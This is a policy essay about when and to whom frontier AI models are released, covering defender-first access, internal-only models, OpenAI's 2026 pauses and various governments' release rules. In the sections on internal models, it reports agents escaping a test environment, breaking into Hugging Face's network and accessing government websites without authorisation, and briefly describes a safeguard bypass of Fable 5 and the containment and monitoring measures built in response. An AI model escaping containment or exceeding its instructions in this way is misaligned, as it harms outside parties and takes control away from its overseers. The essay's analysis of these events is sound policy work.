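OpenAI's Daybreak has had two levels of access since August. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes Daybreak Blue as offering general models without the filters that can block legitimate security work. Daybreak Red offers models trained for the most sensitive tasks. In an internal test of advanced hacking requests, the Red model GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%, while the general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its usual filters and 2% through Blue. OpenAI verifies users' identities and monitors their work. It also said individual users would need hardware security keys from September.

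This kind of advantage has no set end date, but it lasts only while the checks on applicants and the public model's refusals work. A criminal who passes as a researcher gets the defenders' model, and one who gets around the public model's refusals or downloads an adequate open-weight model may not need it.

OpenAI reports far more repairs than Anthropic. Between March and June, its Codex Security tool scanned more than 30,000 codebases. Human reviewers marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and an automated process judged over 500,000 fixed. These figures are weak evidence about Daybreak itself, which began two months after the tool. They also cover findings of every kind, so comparing them with VulnCheck's 217 would be misleading.

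Patch the Planet, a part of Daybreak, addresses the shortage of maintainers. OpenAI pays security researchers to check reports, remove duplicates and help prepare patches before the maintainers see them. By June, more than 30 open-source projects, including curl and Python, had agreed to take part. The first five-day effort found hundreds of issues for review and produced dozens of accepted patches. Wiz, the internet company Cloudflare and others also helped prepare protections against the PHP flaws before they became public. Based on the evidence from Glasswing, this help may be worth more to a volunteer than access to a stronger model.

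### Who has to wait

About 200 organisations had received or been promised Mythos Preview by early June, but Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. It gave priority to those whose software many others use, and estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration access, since a fix that Mozilla makes to Firefox, for example, protects everyone who installs the update.

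Early access does much less for a town whose water system runs on custom software, or for a hospital that can't switch off its scanners to update them. Patches can even put slow users at greater risk, because attackers can study a patch to find a flaw that those users still have. In Landolt and colleagues' game, attackers stopped relying on patches for clues once users patched about 45% of machines a week, a rate that would protect every machine in a little over two weeks. They estimate that real users take nine weeks.

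Giving more defenders early access helps more of them prepare but makes a leak more likely. If each recipient independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking its access to an attacker, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with 50 recipients, 18% with 200 and 63% with 1,000. If recipients had the model's weights rather than just hosted access, one leak could end the head start for everyone.

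The developer also has a commercial interest in who is on the list. Glasswing's launch partners included the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose competitors had reason to want the same model. After the free credits ran out, participants were to pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million it produced. Commey notes that restricted access can protect a developer's revenue even if it gives defenders no useful lead. A company may therefore restrict a model for too long, or widen access too early in order to win customers.

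A restricted period can also give governments time to prepare, though it gives them no new authority to stop a release. Anthropic discussed Mythos Preview with American officials and says it worked closely with them before expanding the group with access in June. OpenAI worked with CAISI, the American government's testing centre, to test GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber before deployment.

### Beyond software

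Anthropic says Glasswing will not be the last case in which a capability strengthens both attackers and defenders. But software suits defender-first access unusually well, because the people who can fix a program are usually easy to identify, they can copy a patch at almost no cost, and the patch closes the flaw once users install it.

Medical defenses take much longer to prepare. Suppose an AI model made it easier to design a dangerous virus, and a countermeasure took five years on average to develop and distribute. At Commey's baseline rate for attackers, a six-month window of early access would succeed about 8% of the time, and an unlimited one only 17%. Early access might still help companies that make DNA to order. They could use the model to find dangerous sequences that their screening misses, and fix the screening before the model's public release.

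Banks could likewise use early access to test their fraud checks against fake voices and documents made by a new model. One bank in Project Glasswing has used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. A bank can update its checks for all its customers at once, but customers must still judge for themselves whether to give their passwords to a convincing caller.

Early access is harder to use when the problem is not an attack. Teachers could try a new essay-writing model a term before their students get it and redesign some assignments. But changing a national exam might take years, and by then the students would probably be using a rival developer's model.

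## Models kept inside the company

Internal use limits a model to the developer's own staff, whereas defender-first access gives it to a few outsiders. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

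When a company says it has held back a model, it may have decided not to train it, trained it but left it unused, or used it without selling it. These cases look the same to the public, but only in the first two is the model not being used.

### Reasons to keep a model inside

Keeping a model inside the company prevents most misuse by outsiders. A fraudster can't ask the model for help unless he steals it or has an accomplice on staff. Rivals can't train their own models on its outputs either, so the capability may spread more slowly.

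Keeping a model inside the company also gives the developer time to find faults and leaves open the option of releasing it later. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a serious fault, and three months of internal use would reveal it. Waiting is then worthwhile if the fault would do more than ten times as much harm as depriving the public of the model for those three months. This assumes that internal use harms nobody in the meantime.

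The public can still benefit from an unreleased model's work. Mills notes that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. An unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other results. Some people foresee frontier models staying inside the companies while outsiders get products built with them. Mathematics suits this arrangement unusually well because anyone with the training can check a proof without access to the model that found it. A hospital given a diagnosis by an unreleased model would have to take much more on trust.

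### Harm to people outside

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's network. No customer had access to the experimental models behind the agents, so a ban on releasing them would not have prevented the attack.

OpenAI says the models had reduced safeguards so that it could fully test their hacking abilities. This is a reasonable way to test, since testers learn little about what a model could do if someone got round its refusals when it refuses every dangerous request. But it means the version inside a company can be more dangerous than the one customers would get. In this case the danger came from testing, which is one of the main reasons for keeping a model inside the company.

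California sued OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It adds that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. No court has ruled on the allegations yet. If OpenAI's account is right, the first people to recognise the emergency worked for Hugging Face, the victim, which had no say in the test. The Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) objects that the public "should not be forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves" from such experiments.

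Keeping a model inside the company also prevents outsiders from finding its faults. When a model is on sale, academics, journalists and competitors can examine it, and a government laboratory can open an account. Officials may not know that an internal model exists, and where the law requires its developer to report on it, they learn less from the report than they would from running the model.

The benefits and power of an unreleased model also stay with one firm. Suppose a developer is four months ahead of its rivals and keeps its best model to itself for a year. If the model speeds up the developer's research by 50%, the developer makes 18 months of progress while its rivals make 12, and its lead grows to ten months. The 50% is an illustration, but even a much smaller gain would widen the lead every year. Rivals might have used the model to speed up their own research if the developer had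 sold it. A policy adopted out of caution could therefore leave one company with abilities that no competitor or government can match.

Keeping a model inside the company is a good defence against criminals who would misuse it, at least until they find a substitute. It does much less to protect people from a model that exceeds its instructions, because the model is still running and may still have tools and a network connection.

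### OpenAI's delays in 2026

OpenAI delayed several kinds of work after the attack on Hugging Face. It first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company restored a more limited and secure way to run code "fairly quickly", then decided case by case what else could resume.

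On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached its Critical level for hacking. It said Astra had played no part in the attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow Astra's development, test it more before any release, and pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for some of these measures. It requires safeguards during the development of a model at the Critical level "irrespective of deployment plans", so OpenAI must contain such a model even if it decides not to sell it.

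On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring, which had not previously covered every training run and test in which models used tools. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Some training and testing of Astra continued because it met the new security requirements, but a significant number of other jobs stayed paused. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring increased the computing needed to run the monitored models by roughly 20%.

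OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was at the Critical level, and had launched it as GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, at most five weeks after the first warning. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman had by then discussed a voluntary pause with staff, possibly coordinated with rival companies. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. The shortage gave it a reason to slow down besides safety. That doesn't show that the talk of safety was insincere, but outsiders can't easily tell how much each reason counted.

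OpenAI's next pause, from 20 September to 1 October, was broader. The company stopped both training and evaluating its most capable models after its monitors caught a research model gaining limited access to the internet. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company had also disclosed cases of agents exceeding their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation.

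During that pause, on 28 September, OpenAI said it was holding back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence makes an agent useful for long jobs, but it can also lead the agent to keep going when it meets a restriction.

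In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* turned some of these emergency measures into standing requirements. A model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and again before release to outsiders. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) describes what happens at each stage:

- During research, the model has no live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's models try to break out of the containment. If a model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically.
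- Before employees use the model elsewhere, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Employees can then use it with access to the internet and the company's systems.
- Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and studies the alerts from internal use. Outside parties test the most capable models and their protections against misuse.

These rules treat internal use as a form of deployment with its own dangers, which is a clear improvement on checking a model mainly before its public launch. However, they list outside tests under public release, and by then employees may already have been using the model with an internet connection. A model that OpenAI never meant to sell might never go through those tests.

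The company says that stronger evidence requirements slow its releases but give it more confidence to proceed.

### Doubts among the staff

On 24 November, Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said researchers had no technical way to control the most advanced models, which had proved difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several staff members said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge feared the executives would choose profit over safety.

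This isn't a survey, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. "Many" could mean a large minority or a majority. Still, the sources know more about the unreleased models than almost anyone outside the companies, and OpenAI's record that autumn makes their concern about containment easy to believe.

If the main problem with a model is that nobody can reliably control it, keeping it for internal use is a strange remedy. The model would still be working inside a company that writes software for many people and trains the next generation of models. Those who want to stop training have a more consistent position, though it would require much greater sacrifices. Internal use makes more sense for a model that does what its developer wants but would also help criminals if it were released.

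An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training and included its own use of models. The company also said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security.

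Both companies therefore accept that they may have to wait, but neither response promises outsiders a say in when the waiting ends.

### What the delays say about inevitability

The capabilities in question existed before the public had them, and staff used some of them. A developer can't justify releasing a model by pointing out that it already runs the model internally, because the public would get access to that model only if the developer decided to release it. A defender of early release could cite such internal models as proof that a capability arrives whatever anyone decides about release, but that argument works only if someone other than the developer would obtain the capability.

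OpenAI expects others to catch up. Its action plan for cybersecurity states that "advanced AI capabilities tend to diffuse quickly", and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on the urgency of preparing for similar developments outside the company. Still, OpenAI delayed releases when it judged its safeguards inadequate. A developer can therefore believe that rivals are close behind and still consider a delay of a few weeks worthwhile.

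The delays were too short to show whether companies can sustain this restraint. Open-weight models have recently been about four months behind closed ones, so OpenAI could hold Astra back for five weeks with little risk of an open-weight equivalent appearing first. Nobody knows whether it would have waited six months, particularly if a closed rival had released a similar model in the second month.

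The case of GPT-6.1 Astra shows a different weakness in the inevitability argument. OpenAI held the model back mainly because of how it behaved, and a rival's equally capable model might not have the same fault. The prospect of rivals releasing such models is therefore no reason to release Astra. The argument applies much better to a capability that is dangerous whoever supplies it, such as skill at writing attacks on software.

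Internal use can also make it harder for a developer to pause, because it comes to rely on its models. OpenAI expects that models will soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. Once that happens, switching off a suspect model could disable part of the company's defences, so OpenAI would need a replacement ready before it could safely pause.

### A delay that a government can check

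A voluntary delay has the advantage of speed. OpenAI says it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt the job, and it slowed Astra when it could not rule out a Critical level of capability. A regulator that had to defend its orders in court might need stronger evidence and several months to act.

But outsiders have to take a voluntary delay largely on trust. OpenAI chose what to pause, how long to pause it and what to publish about it. Under its framework, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. EconoTimes reports that the same group settles disagreements about whether to disclose a safety incident. A company that decides which of its own safety incidents to disclose has a conflict of interest.

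California's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests how hard it can be for a government to establish the facts later, even with the power to subpoena evidence. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. The state also alleges that the company disclosed only 28 of at least 80 incidents, or at most 35%, according to *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (Focal News, 2026). OpenAI may dispute the count, but four months after the attack on Hugging Face, the state was still trying to find out how many other incidents there had been.

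Outside assessors working inside the company offer a partial check. On 16 November OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which study AI models and their risks. The assessors would evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models from a secure environment on its premises, under rules covering conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This is far better than a company's unsupported word, because the assessors can see things that customers cannot. But they work there by agreement with OpenAI and have no legal power to stop a model or keep a paused one switched off.

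A government that wanted to verify a delay would need to know which models exist, exactly what the developer has paused, and whether work has resumed. A large training run occupies many processors for weeks, so inspectors with access to the data centres could probably tell whether it had stopped. They would find it harder to tell whether staff were still using a finished model, because that can look like any other work on the same machines. Inspections would also expose valuable secrets to more people, which would increase the risk of a leak.

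Verification matters to rivals as well as to the public. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes the company's view that a developer holding back alone can fall behind, and that common rules would let each developer know what the others had to do. Katja Grace's invented example of a race shows how sure a developer might need to be that its rival will hold back. If one side thinks the other will hold back with probability *q*, holding back yields −10 + 10*q* on average and building yields −6 + 5*q*, so holding back is better only if *q* is above 80%. A report from inspectors who had visited the rival's data centres could provide that much confidence, while a blog post from the rival might not.

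A government could let the company decide whether to pause, since the company can act in seconds, and still have a say in when work resumes. In September OpenAI said that training would restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Under a verified delay, the company would have to show those safeguards to someone who could extend the pause.

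## How governments have tried to control the timing of release

A government that wants a say in when a model is released needs some combination of notice that the model exists or is on its way, testing to find out what it can do, delay so that officials have time to act on the results, and the power to block or withdraw the model against its developer's wishes. Few governments have all four, and a partial set can work badly. For example, officials who can stop a model but have no agreed way to judge it may stop the wrong one.

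### A voluntary window in the United States

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks AI companies to show the government their most capable models early. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the procedure. Agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA) had 60 days to devise classified tests of how well a model can hack. The NSA's director then decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get access. The government helps choose those partners.

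The order gives officials notice and a chance to test a model, but only if the developer agrees. It gives them no power to delay or stop anything, and it disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The 30 days are a maximum, and they end when partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. A model used only inside the company would never reach partners, so officials would see it only if the company chose to show them.

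The order formalised the existing practice of letting government scientists test AI models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to such testing in 2024, and Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The order added the classified threshold and gave an intelligence agency the leading role.

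The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists ways the scheme could miss a problem. A major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. Because the criteria concern hacking, they could exclude a model that was unremarkable at hacking but very good at biology. The scheme also puts sensitive details about the best models into federal computer systems, which makes those systems a more attractive target.

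An earlier, stricter draft gave the government 90 days for its review. Trump was due to sign an order in May but postponed the ceremony a few hours beforehand. According to CNN's *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*, many AI companies wanted a shorter review because models improve so quickly. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by about four months, so a 90-day wait could use up three-quarters of a developer's lead over them, and a 30-day wait about a quarter. The loss is smaller if the review runs alongside tests the developer would have done anyway.

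### The directive that took Fable 5 offline

The administration shut down a model ten days after signing an order that disclaimed any power to block models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and had given only selected security partners access to Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June, the company received an export-control directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

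Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched off both models for everybody because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The rule applied only to foreigners, so a company that had verified its customers' identities could have kept serving Americans.

The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. If Anthropic's results are right, the bypass added almost no risk.

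Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in restoring access to its product. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders have little to check the company's account against.

The directive did not last long. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that this followed a Commerce Department review. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after it became unavailable. The new classifier also blocks harmless programming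 requests more often, which made the product slightly worse for some users.

It can be reasonable for a government to withdraw a model first and check the reported bypass afterwards, because a company can restore access in a day, while nobody can undo a successful attack on a power grid. Fable 5 belonged to a class of models that could find flaws in the software banks and hospitals run on. But a government that withdrew a model after every reported bypass would leave very few on the market. Anthropic thinks no developer can yet make a model that resists every bypass, and warned that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

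Anthropic says the American government and Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The problem was that officials had no agreed view of which failures were serious enough to justify a recall. Anthropic has since begun drafting criteria with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Their proposal scores a bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on the first factor.

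The legal basis for the directive was also doubtful. American export law covers transfers to foreigners inside the country as well as shipments abroad, but an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls it a strained fit for the directive. A foreign user of a hosted model has only potential access to answers the model has not yet generated, and the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access does not count as a release. The department might instead have put the model on its list of controlled items, but the category that would have covered model weights came from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in May 2025.

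The episode still showed how much control a government can have over a hosted model. The directive took effect within hours, and because it named foreign employees, it also covered some of Anthropic's internal use. It would have done little to restrict open weights that people had already downloaded.

### GPT-5.6 and the meaning of "voluntary"

Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before releasing it. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June began a preview for about 20 companies.

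Accounts differ on who chose the 20. The Information quotes a memo in which Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) gives OpenAI's milder description, in which it sent names and the government gave feedback. The White House denied running an approval system, and the technology site Noqta quotes its statement that "no formal permission or clearance was required". All three accounts could be true, because OpenAI waited for permission that the law did not require.

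OpenAI scheduled the general launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. It had said that people would spend two more weeks testing the model's defences before launch, so the government's request may have added little or no delay. The company still objected to the arrangement becoming "the long-term default", partly because it keeps the best tools from developers and businesses.

Several critics concluded that the United States now had a system for licensing AI models that no law had established. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the system "de facto", and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says it is voluntary "in name only". People who usually want less regulation made the same complaint. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had predicted when Trump signed the order that it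 would turn into involuntary approval, and took the cases of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. Roytburg and Nolan report a similar argument from Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who described an informal licensing regime with "no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power".

A company needs a licence, in the ordinary sense, if it has to get permission and will suffer for going ahead without it. OpenAI got something close to permission for each early customer. It also had reason to think it might suffer for refusing, because it had just watched the government take a rival's best product offline. But there is no public evidence that anyone threatened OpenAI, and the company said it cooperated because this looked like the quickest way to a broad release. Quartz (2026) notes that the list of approved customers went further than the order's voluntary terms. "Licensing"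 seems a fair description of what happened in June. Whether it still fits depends on what happens to a company that refuses, and the rules that might specify this are secret.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the framework the order called for, but did not publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the tests and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Officials presented the final version to invited companies on 4 August. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) adds that nobody could scan or photograph it, so the companies were largely relying on memory.

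A few details of the framework have leaked. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) says the government would keep models in high-security environments and log everyone who used them, and that officials from several parts of the administration would share the review. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the text states that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release. The framework has no process for companies to report publicly on accidents involving unreleased models, such as OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face.

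There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. If they were published, hostile states would learn which abilities American intelligence worries about most. Developers could also train a model to do badly on them, deliberately or by accident, and then release it even though it was more dangerous than its score implied.

Schools keep exam questions secret, but they publish the syllabus and the pass mark and tell students how to appeal. The reasons for keeping tests secret do not apply to the rules about who reviews a model, how long they have, or what a company can do if it disagrees. Semafor reports industry concern that companies outside the briefings may stay away because they do not know what they would be agreeing to. Because the scheme is voluntary, this could defeat its purpose. The White House did not answer Semafor's questions about the reasons for secrecy. Ropes & Gray adds that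 a developer may be unable to tell beforehand whether its model crosses the threshold, and that classified criteria do not go through the public comment that federal standards usually receive.

Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the scheme works. Conner lists basic questions that were still unanswered in October, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. The second question matters to Britain, whose institute relies on developers' willingness to share their models.

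SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since made further promises to the administration. They signed an accord with the White House in September, but it gave no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that in December the six agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits, so a company could hire its auditor on 31 December and release a model the next day without breaking them.

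### Europe, China, Britain and California

The European Union's AI Act lets developers release general-purpose models without asking permission, but it imposes duties on them. Since August 2025, developers that offer these models in the EU have had to document them. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, so officials may hear of a model while it is still in training.

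The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce these duties. The Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, but it did not propose changing the August 2026 date for general-purpose models.

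The EU's AI Act gives officials notice before a model's release and the power to stop it, but does not require developers to wait a fixed period for them to respond. Open-weight models are exempt from some documentation requirements unless they pose systemic risk. The Act largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so internal use is mostly exempt too, though it is unclear whether the exemption applies when an internal model helps provide a service to customers.

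Since August 2023, China has required companies to assess the security of a generative AI service and register it with the authorities before releasing it if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which covers most public chatbots. Under a 2024 technical standard, reviewers sample at least 1,000 questions and expect acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions on a separate list of those it should not answer. By the end of 2024, the Chinese internet regulator had registered 302 services.

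China's rules let the government learn about a service, test it, and delay or stop it before the public can use it. But the rules exist largely to control political speech, and much of the testing is for content that the Communist Party forbids, so a model could pass while being very good at hacking. The rules exempt companies that do not serve the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a company's internal use of a model. They also apply to services rather than model files, so a company can publish weights abroad for anyone to download, but someone who builds a Chinese chatbot on those weights has to register the chatbot.

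By agreement with developers, Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release. It can ask a developer to fix faults it finds, but it cannot block the model's release. Its influence depends on its skill and on developers' wish to stay on good terms with it. Developers can also show it internal or open-weight models, but they do not have to.

California's SB 53 applies mainly at release. A large developer must publish a report on a new frontier model by the day it deploys the model, and the law treats open-weight and hosted models alike. The developer must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. It must also send the state confidential summaries of risks from internal use, by default every three months, so a summary may describe a model that staff have already used for weeks. The state can seek penalties of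 up to $1 million per violation but cannot order a developer to delay a release.

| Rule | Notice | Official testing | Delay | Power to stop | Internal use | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US framework | If the developer volunteers | Up to 30 days, by agreement | By agreement | None | Only if the developer submits the model | No limits after release |
| US export-control directive | None | None | None | Yes, used after release | Reached foreign staff | Cannot recall copies |
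| EU AI Act | During training or soon after | Commission may test | No fixed wait | Yes | Mostly exempt | Covered if systemic risk |
| China's registration rules | Before public launch | Yes | Until registration | Yes | Exempt | Only public services built on them |
| UK institute | By agreement | By agreement | None | None | By agreement | By agreement |
| California's SB 53 | Public report by the day of release | None | None | None | Confidential summaries | Covered |

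None of these gives a government a reliable look at every powerful model before a company's own staff start using it.

### Whether the rules delayed anything

China's registration requirement very probably delayed the public release of chatbots. Baidu presented Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, two weeks after the new rules took effect. Other Chinese companies opened their chatbots the same day, which suggests they had all been waiting for the regulator. Invited users could use Ernie Bot during the 168-day delay, part of which occurred because the government was still writing its rules.

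Europeans have also waited for some products. Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023 and to users in the EU on 13 July, 114 days later. The Irish data protection regulator had said in June that Google had not given it enough information about privacy. OpenAI's video generator Sora reached the EU 81 days after its American launch in December 2024. Italy's data protection regulator acted after ChatGPT's release, ordering OpenAI at the end of March 2023 to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks, until it had added privacy notices and other protections.

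These cases are weak evidence about AI law. The two regulators were enforcing privacy law, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply. Companies also launch products in stages for reasons unrelated to regulation, such as translation or a shortage of computers. Google, for example, added dozens of languages to Bard on the day it launched in the EU. OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe and America together on 7 August 2025, five days after the Act's duties began to apply. The Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaching them, so the launch shows only that documentation and notice requirements need not delay a product.

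A regional delay, unlike a general one, leaves the capability available elsewhere. Google kept Bard out of the EU for 114 days, which gave European regulators time to settle the issue they cared about, how Google would treat Europeans' data. During that time, a European criminal could still have used Bard through an American account. A similar delay would have done little against a model that helped people attack software, because the attacker and the victim can be in different countries.

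The delays in America were shorter, at 19 days for Fable 5 and at most 13 for GPT-5.6, but they applied to the newest models and to most users worldwide. Both were shorter than the 30 days the order allows for a review.

### Three bills in Congress

By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would establish in law the power over AI releases that the government had been improvising. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, but they differ in when the government would step in.

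- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards. It would leave most decisions about timing to the developer unless the government stepped in to block a model.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, also on the basis of independent checks. This is licensing in the full sense.
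- The SAFE AI Act, a draft with two Democratic backers and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release and before internal deployment. The Commerce Secretary could block an unacceptably dangerous release.

Only the SAFE AI Act, as described, would have a model tested before the developer's own staff use it, which is when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capability. If officials know they need six months to prepare for the next model, they could in principle ask for that time before the developer has built it.

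The bill's main weakness is its timing. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the other measures would start after 18 months. If Congress had passed the bill in December 2026, they would have applied from June 2028. With a lag of about four months, open-weight models would have matched December's best public models by about April 2027, more than a year before the measures applied. Until then, the government would be able to halt models but would lack the tests and standards to guide that decision, as in June 2026, although this time its power would come from a statute.

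A statute would give the government stronger legal authority to control releases. Just Security argues that the administration could not have made its June order mandatory without relying on an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. Anthropic has said that it wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, through a statutory process that is transparent and based on technical facts.

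### The case against approval before release

Companies worry most about delay. An approval office with too few staff can hold up a good model for months. Suppose the office reviews one model at a time and takes a month on each. If developers submit 15 models a year, it will finish 12, and after two years the backlog will take six months to clear. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on release could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies develop and sell competing models.

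A law can limit the wait by letting a model launch after, say, 30 days unless officials object and give reasons. Much of the review can also run alongside the developer's own tests, as may have happened with GPT-5.6. But under a deadline, an overworked office will let some models through without reviewing them properly, so the office needs enough staff. Customers may well find a predictable month's wait before launch less disruptive than losing a product overnight three days after launch, as Fable 5's users did.

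Approval can also protect the companies that already have it. A firm like Google can pay lawyers and security staff to deal with a regulator, which a startup may not have. Early access to models can be an advantage, and Ropes & Gray note that choosing trusted partners could create a tier of favoured companies. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the unpublished framework, which their largest competitors had helped to revise.

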